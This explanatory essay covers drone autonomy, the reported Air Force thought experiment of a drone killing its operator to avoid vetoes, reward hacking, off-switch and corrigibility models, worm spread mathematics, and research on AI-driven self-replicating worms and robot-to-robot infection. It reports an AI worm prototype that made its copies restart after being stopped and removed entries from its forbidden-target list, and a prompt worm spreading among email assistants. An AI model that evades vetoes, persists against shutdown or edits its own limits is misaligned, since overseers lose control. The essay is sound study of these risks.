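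He reported a couple of dead soldiers and one destroyed truck. There is no recording of the attack, so the people who inspected the area had to infer from the bodies and the truck what had killed the soldiers. Artillery and piloted drones were also killing people on this front, and inspectors might not be able to tell from a later flight which deaths the quadcopters had caused. UNIAN, another Ukrainian outlet, adds that nobody knows how well the quadcopters chose and hit targets compared with human pilots.

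The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the government's official position is that it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy said that a defence ministry ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack had prevented wider use. A Ukrainian major not involved in the test told New Scientist that his regiment always keeps an operator involved.

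A more senior source, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, has since said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Tom's Hardware reports that the targets were fuel storage and military equipment, and Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those attacks. Fedorov's statement makes the technology in Kokhanovskyy's account more believable, but it doesn't confirm the deaths near Chasiv Yar.

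Even if the account is accurate, the quadcopters weren't rogue, because their users had authorised them to attack anything in the area. Nobody could stop them once they had switched modes, but the users had chosen that too. If a quadcopter had killed a medic or a farmer there, the attack would have been within that permission. The broader the permission, the fewer actions fall outside it, which is why rules on human judgement over weapons concentrate on what commanders may delegate.

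The Molniya is harder to classify. If its users had trained it to attack propane tanks, selecting them was within its orders. But they probably hadn't intended it to hit an apartment building, and with no control link they couldn't have diverted it. It arguably fit the definition of rogue in its last few seconds, but only because it failed to avoid an obstacle.

### The Air Force drone that never attacked its operator

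In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who worked on AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone in a simulation. According to the society's summary, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. When the operator forbade some strikes, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that killing the operator would lose points, so it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to reach it.

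The story spread quickly as a report of a real experiment. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied it on 2 June, saying, "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reports that she also said the service had run no such simulations and that Hamilton's remarks were probably taken out of context. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken, but maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that.

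So the story can serve as an argument, but not as evidence of how any drone has behaved. We can test the argument with simple arithmetic.

A drone finds ten targets, and its software receives 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator vetoes four of them. The drone earns 60 points if it obeys, but it can earn 100 if it first disables the veto and then destroys all ten. The scoring doesn't reward hostility to the operator, but the vetoes reduce the score by 40 points, so any action that removes them raises the total if it loses fewer than 40 points itself.

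The obvious correction is to subtract, say, 1,000 points for harming the operator. The table shows the scores with this penalty, and then with a similar penalty added for damaging the radio mast.

| What the drone does | Original scoring | Penalty for harming the operator | Penalty for the mast as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks the operator, then all ten targets | 100 | −900 | −900 |
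| Destroys the mast, then all ten targets | 100 | 100 | −900 |
| Flies out of radio range before the veto, then attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each penalty removes one method, but the machine can still gain the 40 points by another. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it applies only to methods the designers have listed. The designers could try to forbid all interference with the veto, but they would then have to define interference in terms that software can measure, and the machine could still gain the 40 points through any gap in the definition.

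Destroying the mast raises the drone's score only if the drone may fire when it receives no message. If every strike needs a positive approval, the drone scores 60 by obeying and zero by destroying the mast, because no approvals can reach it. Requiring approval therefore solves the mast problem in this example, but software that could forge an approval, or show the operator a misleading picture, would still score 100.

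Designers could instead reward the drone for obeying. At 10 points per veto, it earns 60 + 40 = 100 by complying and 100 by disabling the veto, so it gains nothing from interference. But the reward has to be exact. At 15 points, a drone that proposes ten terrible targets and has them all vetoed earns 150, more than it could earn by doing its job. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analysed a more general version of this compensation in *Corrigibility* and found that even when the amounts balance, the machine has no reason to keep the veto working, because it scores the same without it.

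A drone with a score would attack its operator only if its software could take an action that disables the veto and could discover that doing so raises its score. An image recogniser that picks out propane tanks in a camera frame can do neither. A program that learns by trial and error would have to try attacking the operator during training, in a simulator where the programmers had made it possible to kill the operator and end the vetoes that way. An AI agent that plans in words might work out without practice that killing the operator would end the vetoes, and agents on computer networks have already exceeded the scope their operators gave them.

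Researchers have observed this problem in harmless settings. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the course. The program had no operator to remove, but it found a way to score that its designers hadn't thought to exclude.

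### Treating a veto as information

In the Air Force story, the drone still counts a vetoed target as worth 10 points and treats the operator as an obstacle to collecting them. A commander would normally infer from the veto that the target is probably not worth 10 points. It may be a decoy, or a missile site beside a hospital.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models this idea mathematically. In the game, a robot aims to do what a human values but is uncertain how much the human values a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

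The drone example can use the same rules. Let each target have a 60 per cent chance of being a genuine missile site, worth 10 points to the commander, and a 40 per cent chance of being something whose destruction would cost the commander 50. The drone can't tell them apart, but the operator can. The expected value per target is:

- Strike without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14
- Never strike: 0
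- Ask, and obey the answer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Over ten targets, asking is worth 60 points and disabling the veto is worth −140. The drone now does better by protecting the radio mast, because the mast carries information the drone needs.

The same reasoning gives the general result. Let U be the action's value to the human, and E the average over everything the robot considers possible. Acting without asking is worth E[U], and switching off is worth zero. A human who knows U and chooses sensibly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so waiting for the human's decision is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as much as the better of the other two options, and strictly more whenever the robot considers both positive and negative values of U possible.

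That result depends on the operator answering sensibly. If the penalty for a bad strike falls from 50 points to 5, striking without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. Asking an operator who never makes a mistake is worth 6. But if the drone expects the operator to be wrong 30 per cent of the time, for good and bad targets alike, asking is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.6, and the drone does better by ignoring the operator. The break-even point is an error rate of 25 per cent. Sometimes ignoring a bad operator would be better for the commander, but the drone would also ignore a good operator if it overestimated their error rate.

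The drone also has less reason to defer to its operator as it becomes more certain. If it is 99 per cent sure that a target is genuine, and a mistake still loses 5 points, striking at once is worth 9.85 and asking a perfect operator is worth 9.9. If asking causes a delay that reduces the score by a tenth of a point, the drone will strike without asking. This would be acceptable if its confidence were justified. But the Patriot software in 2003 classified the Tornado as a missile, and a drone equally certain of a wrong classification would have little reason to ask.

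In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) constructed cases in which a robot ignores an instruction to shut down because its designers gave it a flawed picture of what humans might value. The robot's starting assumptions rule out the true reason for the instruction. Similarly, if a drone's software cannot represent "beside a hospital" as a cost, it has to explain an operator's veto of a strike there as an error. Designers can make the software uncertain about the goal, but they still have to include the right goal among the possibilities.

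The drone must also be able to check with its commander. A Molniya without an antenna can only strike on its own estimate or hold its fire. In the original example, striking is worth −14 and holding fire is worth 0, so software that scored outcomes as its commander does would not strike. With the milder 5-point penalty, striking is worth 4, so the same software would strike.

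## How self-spreading programs got beyond their makers' control

A worm copies itself across a network and uses each machine it enters to attack others, whereas someone who takes over a drone by hand gains only that drone. The worm's maker chooses the first machine and writes the rules that the copies follow, but often has no way to recall the copies after that, so any mistake in the rules spreads with them.

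### How a worm gets from one machine to the next

A worm on an infected machine first looks for other machines, for instance by trying nearby network addresses. It then has to get into one, perhaps through a software flaw, a guessed password or a service left open to the network. Once in, it copies its files to the new machine. Something then has to start the new copy so that it can begin its own search, and restart it after a reboot if the copy is to last.

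A failure at any step ends that line of infection. A firewall can hide the other machines, and a patch can close the flaw. The copy may arrive on a platform that can't run it. If it exists only in memory, switching the machine off removes it.

### Creeper, the Morris worm and Stuxnet

In 1971 Bob Thomas, of the research company BBN, wrote Creeper to test whether a program could travel between computers. It moved among PDP-10 mainframes on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a message inviting people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that left a copy behind each time it moved, which made it harder to remove because someone had to find every copy. A second program, Reaper, travelled the network and deleted Creeper. Creeper was an experiment and did no known damage, so it would be an exaggeration to call this an escape.

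Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, lost control of a program he released on the evening of 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It could enter two common types of Unix machine in several ways, including through flaws in the mail software and easily guessed passwords. It didn't delete files or steal anything. A common estimate is that it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though that figure began as a rough guess.

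The damage came from the worm's copying rule, which a federal appeals court described in 1991 when it upheld Morris's conviction. Before copying itself, the worm checked whether the target already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by setting their machines to always return "yes," so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven when it received that response. He also expected ordinary restarts, every week or two, to clear out any copies that built up.

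A rough calculation shows how badly he misjudged the ratio. Suppose the worm has already reached every vulnerable machine and each copy contacts five machines an hour. Every answer is now yes, so each copy starts 5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.7 new copies an hour. The number of copies on each machine doubles about every hour, until the machines become too slow to do anything else.

Restarts would have come far too late to stop copies from accumulating. If a copy lasts ten days on average and makes five contacts an hour, it makes 1,200 contacts and starts about 170 further copies. To keep the number of copies steady, Morris's program would have had to ignore only about one "yes" in 1,200.

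When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. According to the court, the network was so clogged that the message didn't get through until it was too late.

Stuxnet's makers were much more careful. A Belarusian security company found the worm in June 2010, and analysts worked out that it was designed to damage uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged responsibility. Its payload, the part of a worm that does the intended damage, acted only if it detected particular Siemens industrial controllers connected to particular motor drives running at high speeds.

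Stuxnet's rules for spreading were much broader than its rules for doing damage. Natanz's control systems were not on the internet, so Stuxnet had to travel on USB sticks and through local networks, infecting ordinary Windows computers along the way. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines by late September 2010, roughly 60 per cent in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries.

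Stuxnet's makers had tried to limit its spread. A copy on a USB stick normally deleted itself after infecting three machines, and the worm had an expiry date in June 2012. But the three-machine limit still allowed exponential growth. If each stick infected three machines and each of those infected one new stick, the tenth generation alone would contain 3¹⁰ = 59,049 machines. Stuxnet's other ways of spreading had no three-machine limit. Accounts differ on whether the worm got out of Natanz or spread from the Iranian contractors whose computers it infected first, but the makers' limits allowed either.

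### When an infection grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists' simple model of contagion also works for worms. Suppose a worm could infect N machines on a network, and at some moment I of them are infected and S are not. An infected machine would infect β others a day if all the rest were still uninfected, and owners clean and patch a share γ of the infected machines each day.

- New infections per day: β × I × S/N
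- Removals per day: γ × I
- Change in the number infected: (β × S/N − γ) × I

The factor S/N accounts for wasted attempts, since some machines the worm tries are already infected. At the beginning S/N is almost 1, so the infection grows if β is larger than γ.

An infected machine stays infected for 1/γ days on average and infects β others per day. The reproduction number, R = β/γ, is the average number of machines that each infected machine infects at the start of an outbreak. The infection grows if R is above one and dies out if it is below one.

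If owners protect a share p of the machines before the worm arrives, only a share 1 − p of its attempts can succeed, so R falls to R × (1 − p). That is below one when p is greater than 1 − 1/R.

If a worm infects two machines a day from each host and lasts two days on each, then R = 4, and 100 infected machines would infect 400 others if none were protected. The share to protect is 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent, at which 100 infected machines infect only another 100 and the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks. With 80 per cent protected, successive generations number 100, 80, 64 and so on, and the outbreak ends after about 500 infections. With 70 per cent protected, they number 100, 120, 144 and so on, and the worm keeps spreading until it begins to run out of machines to infect.

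Owners can get the same result by cleaning machines faster. If they cut the average infection from two days to half a day, R falls from 4 to 1, even if no machines were protected in advance.

In the model, every machine can reach every other equally easily. In a real network, a file server may be able to infect hundreds of machines and a printer none, so protecting the server matters more than you would expect from the average. R also doesn't measure speed, so a worm with an R of 4 may take an hour or a month to infect four machines.

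With most worms, it has been simple to tell whether a machine was protected. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, spread through a single Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier. It could not spread to a machine with that patch installed, whatever other flaws the machine had.

### A worm that devises its own attacks

A worm that can search for weaknesses is harder to keep out of a machine that has several. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which an AI model examines each target, identifies possible vulnerabilities, writes an attack and tries something else if the attack fails. The researchers withheld many details to make the worm harder to copy.

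The model was unmodified and open-weight, meaning its developer had published the weights for anyone to download. It came out in 2025 and fits on a single graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Models of this size lose track of long tasks and write faulty code, so the harness managed much of the attack. It divided the attack into eight phases, gave the model only the information relevant to each, and made it drop approaches that kept failing. It also supplied reference material about known flaws. The researchers found that the model was bad at installing copies of the worm, so they wrote tools for that too.

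Most machines on an office network can't run such a model, so in the design, a copy of the worm on a camera or an old server sends its queries to a copy on a machine with a GPU, which runs the model and returns the answers. The worm can still use the weaker device to reach other machines.

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that included Linux servers, Windows machines and simulated smart devices. In each run, the worm started on one machine with no information about the network, and nobody intervened. Because the worm could alter its own code, and therefore its logs, the researchers also inspected the machines directly to confirm what it had done.

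| Result | Average per run | Share of the 33 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Hosts exploited, with administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Hosts on which a new copy ran | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts, or 70 per cent. Guan and colleagues give the share as 73.8 per cent, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats that figure, but it matches the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm managed to exploit (23.1 of 31.3). The chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two of the runs.

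Only 44 per cent of exploitation attempts succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had found the right weakness but made a mistake in the attack itself, such as misplacing a quotation mark. Retrying made up for much of this, as different copies attacked the hard hosts again and sometimes got in. If each attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance, the probability of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.56³ ≈ 82 per cent. The real attempts weren't independent, since some hosts remained uncompromised throughout a run.

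### Why one patch is not enough

The flaw that WannaCry used was present on one of the 33 hosts. Patching it would have kept WannaCry out of the whole network, but would have kept the AI worm out of at most that host and any others reached through it. The other hosts had different weaknesses, many of which were not software bugs. Some had default passwords or services that required no login, and others accepted a password that the worm could find elsewhere on the network.

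Nicolas Papernot, who led the research, also says in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that defenders used to fix a known set of flaws. He says they now have to anticipate every weakness a device might have, including a reused password or a badly configured database.

In the spread model, a patch that closes the only flaw a fixed worm can use reduces its R from 4 to zero if everyone installs it. If the same flaw is an adaptive worm's only way into 10 per cent of the machines, the patch reduces that worm's R only from 4 to 3.6. To stop it, owners still have to protect 75 per cent of the machines, and a machine counts as protected only if the worm can't find any way in.

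New flaws make this harder. Three of the hosts had vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and the worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three, it could draw on publicly available instructions for exploiting the flaw, which were in the researchers' reference library. Criminals can read the same instructions, but a worm that fetched them automatically could try them on many networks before the owners had installed a patch.

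### What the makers didn't plan

The prototype sometimes did things that the researchers hadn't designed or asked for. In two runs it set its copies to restart automatically if someone stopped them. At various points it also found the list of addresses it wasn't allowed to attack and removed the one it wanted to attack. The outer barriers, which it couldn't reach, still held.

In another run, the researchers accidentally packed a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave across the network. The researchers left this run out of the results.

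The spread model predicts this second wave. Removing nearly every copy makes the outbreak small, but it doesn't reduce R if the machines are still as easy to enter. The researchers would have had to change the passwords as well as stop the processes.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

In the 15 main runs, the worm's reasoning ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated network, rather than on the GPUs it captured, because the researchers had only 30. Every copy sent its requests back through the chain of earlier copies to the first infected machine, which forwarded them to the pool. Switching off that machine would apparently have cut off the reasoning for all the others in these runs, although Guan and colleagues claim that their design has no single point whose removal would stop the worm.

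The researchers separately tested whether the worm could set up its own model, using five hosts with GPUs. The worm began with administrator passwords and only had to install the model, start it and launch a copy that used it. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Together, the two experiments make a self-sustaining worm plausible, but no single run included all the steps of breaking into a machine, setting up the model there and using that model to spread.

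The shared pool may also explain why the worm's early growth was roughly linear. Under the model of contagion, an outbreak should accelerate at first, because each new copy infects others. But each run had enough computing power for about ten questions at a time, so extra copies probably had to wait.

A worm that relied on captured GPUs would need a second reproduction number, counting only the new GPUs captured through each existing one. In the test network, 5 of the 33 hosts, or 15 per cent, counted as GPU machines. If one captured GPU could direct the infection of 20 hosts before its owner noticed, about three of those hosts would have a suitable GPU. At a success rate of 68.8 per cent, the worm would get its model running on about two of them, so its supply of GPUs would grow. If only one host in a hundred had a suitable GPU, the figure would be 20 × 0.01 × 0.688 ≈ 0.14, and the worm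 would soon have many infected machines but no GPUs to run its model.

The test network was also unusually easy to attack. Every host had at least one weakness, every host could reach every other, and no antivirus or other active defence was running. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, gaining roughly three hosts a day, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. If nine out of ten hosts had been secure and the worm had spent as long on each secure host as on each vulnerable one, it would have gained about one host every three days, giving administrators much more time to notice it.

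Defenders would probably have noticed the worm, since the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation. It adds that defenders can still block the worm's paths by dividing up the network, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected hosts and patching. A real attacker might add ways to hide, and nobody has measured how well a model of this size would do against a monitored network.

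Security professionals have reacted similarly. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet told TechTarget that the old systems and inconsistent settings in real company networks make spreading harder than in a laboratory. He expects attackers to use AI first for separate parts of an attack, such as finding targets or abusing stolen passwords. That seems likely, though inconsistent settings are also the sort of weakness the worm exploited.

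People built and launched the worm. Papernot stressed to The Standard that a human starts such an agent, even if it then replicates without help. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI agent would start spreading on its own initiative. The paper was still under peer review when the team released it. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* gives the release date as 2 June 2026.

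### Worms made of text

An earlier kind of AI worm spreads by copying a message rather than a program. Guan and colleagues discuss one that Stav Cohen and colleagues wrote to spread among AI email assistants. An assistant stores the message with its other mail and later retrieves it while composing a reply. Instructions in the message lead the assistant to include the same text in what it sends, and the recipient's assistant may then do the same.

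Such a prompt worm spreads text. It doesn't take over the recipient's computer or install a model there, and it can't infect a machine that has no AI assistant reading its messages. An operating system patch wouldn't stop it, because the worm relies on the assistant's normal ability to read and send mail.

### Smaller models on cheaper machines

Self-replicating AI models may not need an expensive GPU for much longer. Zhou and Freeman, who work for the AI company Anthropic, estimate in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026) that small models could be months away from copying themselves across cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes.

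The team tested parts of the process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters set up a working AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the team also ran a larger model across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second. In a third test, GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, spread a small model to all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test could do this without help from GLM-5.2.

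GLM-5.2 managed the spread without copying itself. It ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were far too small for it. The smaller models that might fit on the devices couldn't manage the spread. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech co-wrote a study of the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices that helped knock major websites offline in 2016. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he said he expects self-replicating models to appear, but pointed out that the break-in in Anthropic's test was trivial and the network was emulated. He added that Mirai already ran on many types of device, although people had to adapt it to each new type of chip. He thinks AI could take over that work and make attacks cheaper, but not fundamentally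 different. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois found the results unsurprising, but cautioned in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that nobody had independently verified them.

Such a worm would be slow. If attacking one target takes 300 calls to the model and each answer is 500 tokens long, the worm needs 150,000 tokens per target. At 0.39 tokens per second, the 15 TV boxes would take about four and a half days to produce them. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect the number of copies to take days to double.

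A worm that spreads slowly can still have a high reproduction number (R) if nobody removes it. Owners have little reason to inspect a TV box that still plays films. If each infection took five days to produce another and lasted for 100 days, R would be 20, and owners would have to protect 95 per cent of the devices to stop the spread.

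## Spread from one drone or robot to another

Unlike smart TV boxes, drones and robots move around, so an infected one could carry a worm to machines that have never shared a network with it. Researchers have passed an infection from one robot to another in a test and have simulated larger outbreaks.

### Why fleets are easy to infect

A fleet usually consists of many copies of one machine, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. A worm with a single fixed attack could therefore spread through a fleet, though it might fail on an office network of different computers. Different models may also share a weakness. GCVE's *Unitree Multiple Robotic Products Command Injection* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, covers two robot dogs and two humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree. All four models run firmware derived from the same code.

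Makers also reuse keys. According to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*, every Unitree G1 humanoid had the same encryption key built into its software, as did other Unitree models. Someone who extracts such a key from one robot can use it on all the others.

Giving each machine its own digital certificate doesn't help if the maker's servers accept that certificate for other machines too. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes this flaw in Shark robot vacuums, which used individual certificates to connect to Amazon's cloud. A researcher bought two vacuums and found that he could use one's certificate to control the other from any distance, as long as both used the same cloud region. In one region, he counted about 674,000 serial numbers that gave the kind of reply linked to the command feature.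 SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals had exploited it.

Attackers can also get into a robot by radio. A new robot doesn't have its owner's Wi-Fi password, so a phone sends it the password over Bluetooth. If the robot keeps accepting Bluetooth messages after set-up without checking who sent them, a stranger nearby can get in, and so can another robot, because it has the same Bluetooth radio.

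Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference had catalogued 255 security flaws in robots by November 2026. Attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group could confirm a fix for only 127 of the 255.

### Hijacked drones and infected lamps

In December 2013 the security researcher Samy Kamkar published the design of SkyJack, a drone that hijacked other drones. He fitted a small computer and an extra radio to a Parrot AR.Drone 2, a toy quadcopter that did not encrypt its Wi-Fi link or authenticate its pilot. SkyJack searched for other Parrot drones, disconnected their owners and took control of the drones.

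SkyJack could take over many drones one after another. Kamkar called the captured drones zombies, but they couldn't capture others because they lacked SkyJack's added computer and radio, so grounding SkyJack would have ended the spread.

Maldrone, a program that Rahul Sasi demonstrated in 2015, ran on the captured drone itself and let a remote attacker override the drone's control software. Yu and colleagues describe it as the first backdoor for the AR.Drone's Linux system. They also call it a virus, but their account includes no way for it to copy itself to another drone.

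In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2017), Eyal Ronen, Colin O'Flynn and colleagues designed a worm for Philips Hue smart lamps, which communicate over ZigBee, a low-power radio standard. A lamp was supposed to accept a new controller only at very close range, but a flaw let the researchers take lamps over from much farther away. Philips protected the lamps' firmware updates with a shared key, which the researchers recovered by measuring how much power a lamp used while it checked an update. Using the key and the range flaw, an infected lamp could install malicious firmware on its neighbours, and each of those could do the same.

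The team put its equipment on a quadcopter and took over lamps in an office building from a few hundred metres away. It tested the steps of the attack but didn't release a worm, and Philips fixed the range flaw before the team published.

### Unitree's walking robots

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in how Unitree robots receive their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robots would run commands hidden in those settings with full system privileges. The only protection was encryption, and Makris had already published its built-in keys in July.

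The two researchers called the flaw "wormable" because an infected robot could search for others in Bluetooth range and infect them automatically. But the demonstration they published only makes a robot reboot. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rated the flaw on 30 September and answered "no" to whether attackers could automate an attack, according to the GCVE entry, which gives no reason. CISA may have been thinking of attackers on the internet, who can't search for robots that are reachable only by Bluetooth. If so, its rating doesn't contradict the researchers' claim about robots within Bluetooth range of each other.

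Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May, and they told IEEE Spectrum that the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network until then. He also said that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get, so finding more flaws in them doesn't show that other makers' robots are safer.

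Olivier Laflamme did test robot-to-robot spread a year later. On 27 August 2026 he published two ways of taking full control of the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid. One works from a network the robot is on, and the other begins over Bluetooth. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots. The computer he took over runs the motors, camera and speakers.

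The robot accepted the opening Bluetooth message from anyone, but later steps required its secret key. Unitree's cloud service would supply that key to any logged-in customer without checking that the customer owned the robot. Laflamme used these weaknesses to make one G1 attack another automatically. He limited the test to two robots in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

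The infection spread only once, from the first robot to the second. Showing a chain would have required at least a third robot, out of range of the first, that caught the infection from the second. It is also hard to tell from the test how often an attack would fail among dozens of robots, where there would be interference, different settings and people switching robots off.

Every new infection needed a key from Unitree's servers, so the company could stop this version of the attack for all its robots at once. Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and he confirmed that the fix broke his demonstration. An attacker who had already collected a robot's key could still use it, as could anyone with access to the owner's account.

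Laflamme praised Unitree's security team this time, and the company paid him $6,700 in rewards. In late August, The Hacker News could not identify a firmware version that fixed the flaws in the robot itself. Modern Robotics & A.I. later reported that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, apparently blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it.

Owners who updated a G1 to protect it from UniPwn may have installed a version with the newer flaws. The catalogue entry for UniPwn lists G1 firmware up to 1.4.4 as vulnerable, and the new flaws affect versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to Хакер.

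No published account of these cases, from SkyJack to the G1, describes a machine being infected outside a researcher's test. CISA had seen only a proof of concept for UniPwn. But an outbreak could be hard to notice. Makris warned that malware could start up with the robot, send out data and secretly block new firmware. An infected robot might still walk normally.

### How many neighbours an infection needs

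The simple model of contagion assumes that every machine can reach every other. An infected robot using Bluetooth can reach only nearby robots, so the spread depends on how far apart the robots are.

Suppose N robots stand at random positions on a flat floor of area A, and each can infect any other within a distance r. The circle a robot can reach has an area of πr², so the average number of neighbours in range is about N × πr² ÷ A. With an assumed range of 10 metres, the circle covers 314 square metres. On a floor of 2,000 square metres:

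- 40 robots: 40 × 314 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 6.3 neighbours
- 20 robots: 20 × 314 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 3.1 neighbours

An infection needs more than two neighbours per robot to spread widely. Each robot catches it from one neighbour and must pass it to another, but a robot's neighbours are often near each other, so many attacks reach robots that are already infected. At low density, the robots form small separate groups, and an infection can't leave the group it starts in. Above a critical density, one connected cluster contains a large share of the robots.

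Mathematicians call this continuum percolation. Stephan Mertens and Cristopher Moore calculated the critical density in *Continuum Percolation Thresholds in Two Dimensions* (2012). They drew a disc around each point and counted two points as connected if their discs overlapped, meaning the points were less than two disc radii apart. The large cluster appears when the discs' areas add up to 1.128 times the area of the floor. A robot's range is two disc radii, so the circle within its range has four times the area of a disc, and the threshold is an average of 4 × 1.128 ≈ 4.5 neighbours per robot.

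On the 2,000-square-metre floor, reaching that threshold takes about 29 robots. An infection among 40 robots could reach most of them, while one among 20 would probably stop after a few. Ronen and colleagues used the same threshold to estimate that a lamp worm could spread across Paris if the city had about 15,000 randomly placed lamps. Across the city's 105 square kilometres, each lamp would then have an average of 4.5 neighbours within its 100-metre range.

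The threshold also changes how many robots the owners have to protect. Patching 12 of the 40 at random (30 per cent) would leave the other 28 with about 4.4 vulnerable neighbours each, just under the threshold, which could break up the large cluster. In the simple model, the reproduction number R would be 6.3, so the owners would have to protect 84 per cent.

These figures assume that the robots stand still, that every attack within range succeeds, that nobody cleans an infected robot and that the floor has no edges. Edges reduce the number of neighbours, because part of the circle around a robot near a wall lies outside the room. With edges included, the averages in a hall of 40 by 50 metres are 5.0 neighbours for 40 robots and 2.4 for 20. The threshold is also sharp only for a very large number of machines, so 40 robots might by chance stand in two separate groups, and 20 might form a chain.

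An infection can spread between distant robots if they move. Suppose there is only one robot per 10,000 square metres, far too few for an infection to spread if they all stand still. An infected robot that walks 500 metres in a straight line brings a strip 20 metres wide into range. That strip covers 10,000 square metres, so the robot passes one other robot on average. If it walks five kilometres before anyone removes the infection, it passes an average of ten.

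A drone's speed can hinder the worm's spread as well as help it. A drone flying at 15 metres per second stays within 10 metres of a parked one for at most 1.3 seconds, which may be too short for an attack that has to connect, send data and trigger a restart. Two drones flying in formation stay in range for the whole flight.

### A simulated fleet that fights back

The percolation calculation leaves out defenders. *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which malware and defensive software compete for control of 18 drones that form an emergency communications network in a disaster area. Someone hid malware in every drone's firmware at the factory, and there is no time to replace the drones.

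The malware activates at random times on one of the drones, removes the defensive software and takes full control. It can then block, intercept or flood messages, or attack neighbouring drones. Each attack on a neighbour has a 50 per cent chance of giving the malware a foothold. If the defensive software doesn't remove the foothold by the next turn, the malware takes full control of that drone too. The defenders can try to retake a captured drone from another drone. Each attempt has a 75 per cent chance of success but uses bandwidth that the network needs for messages.

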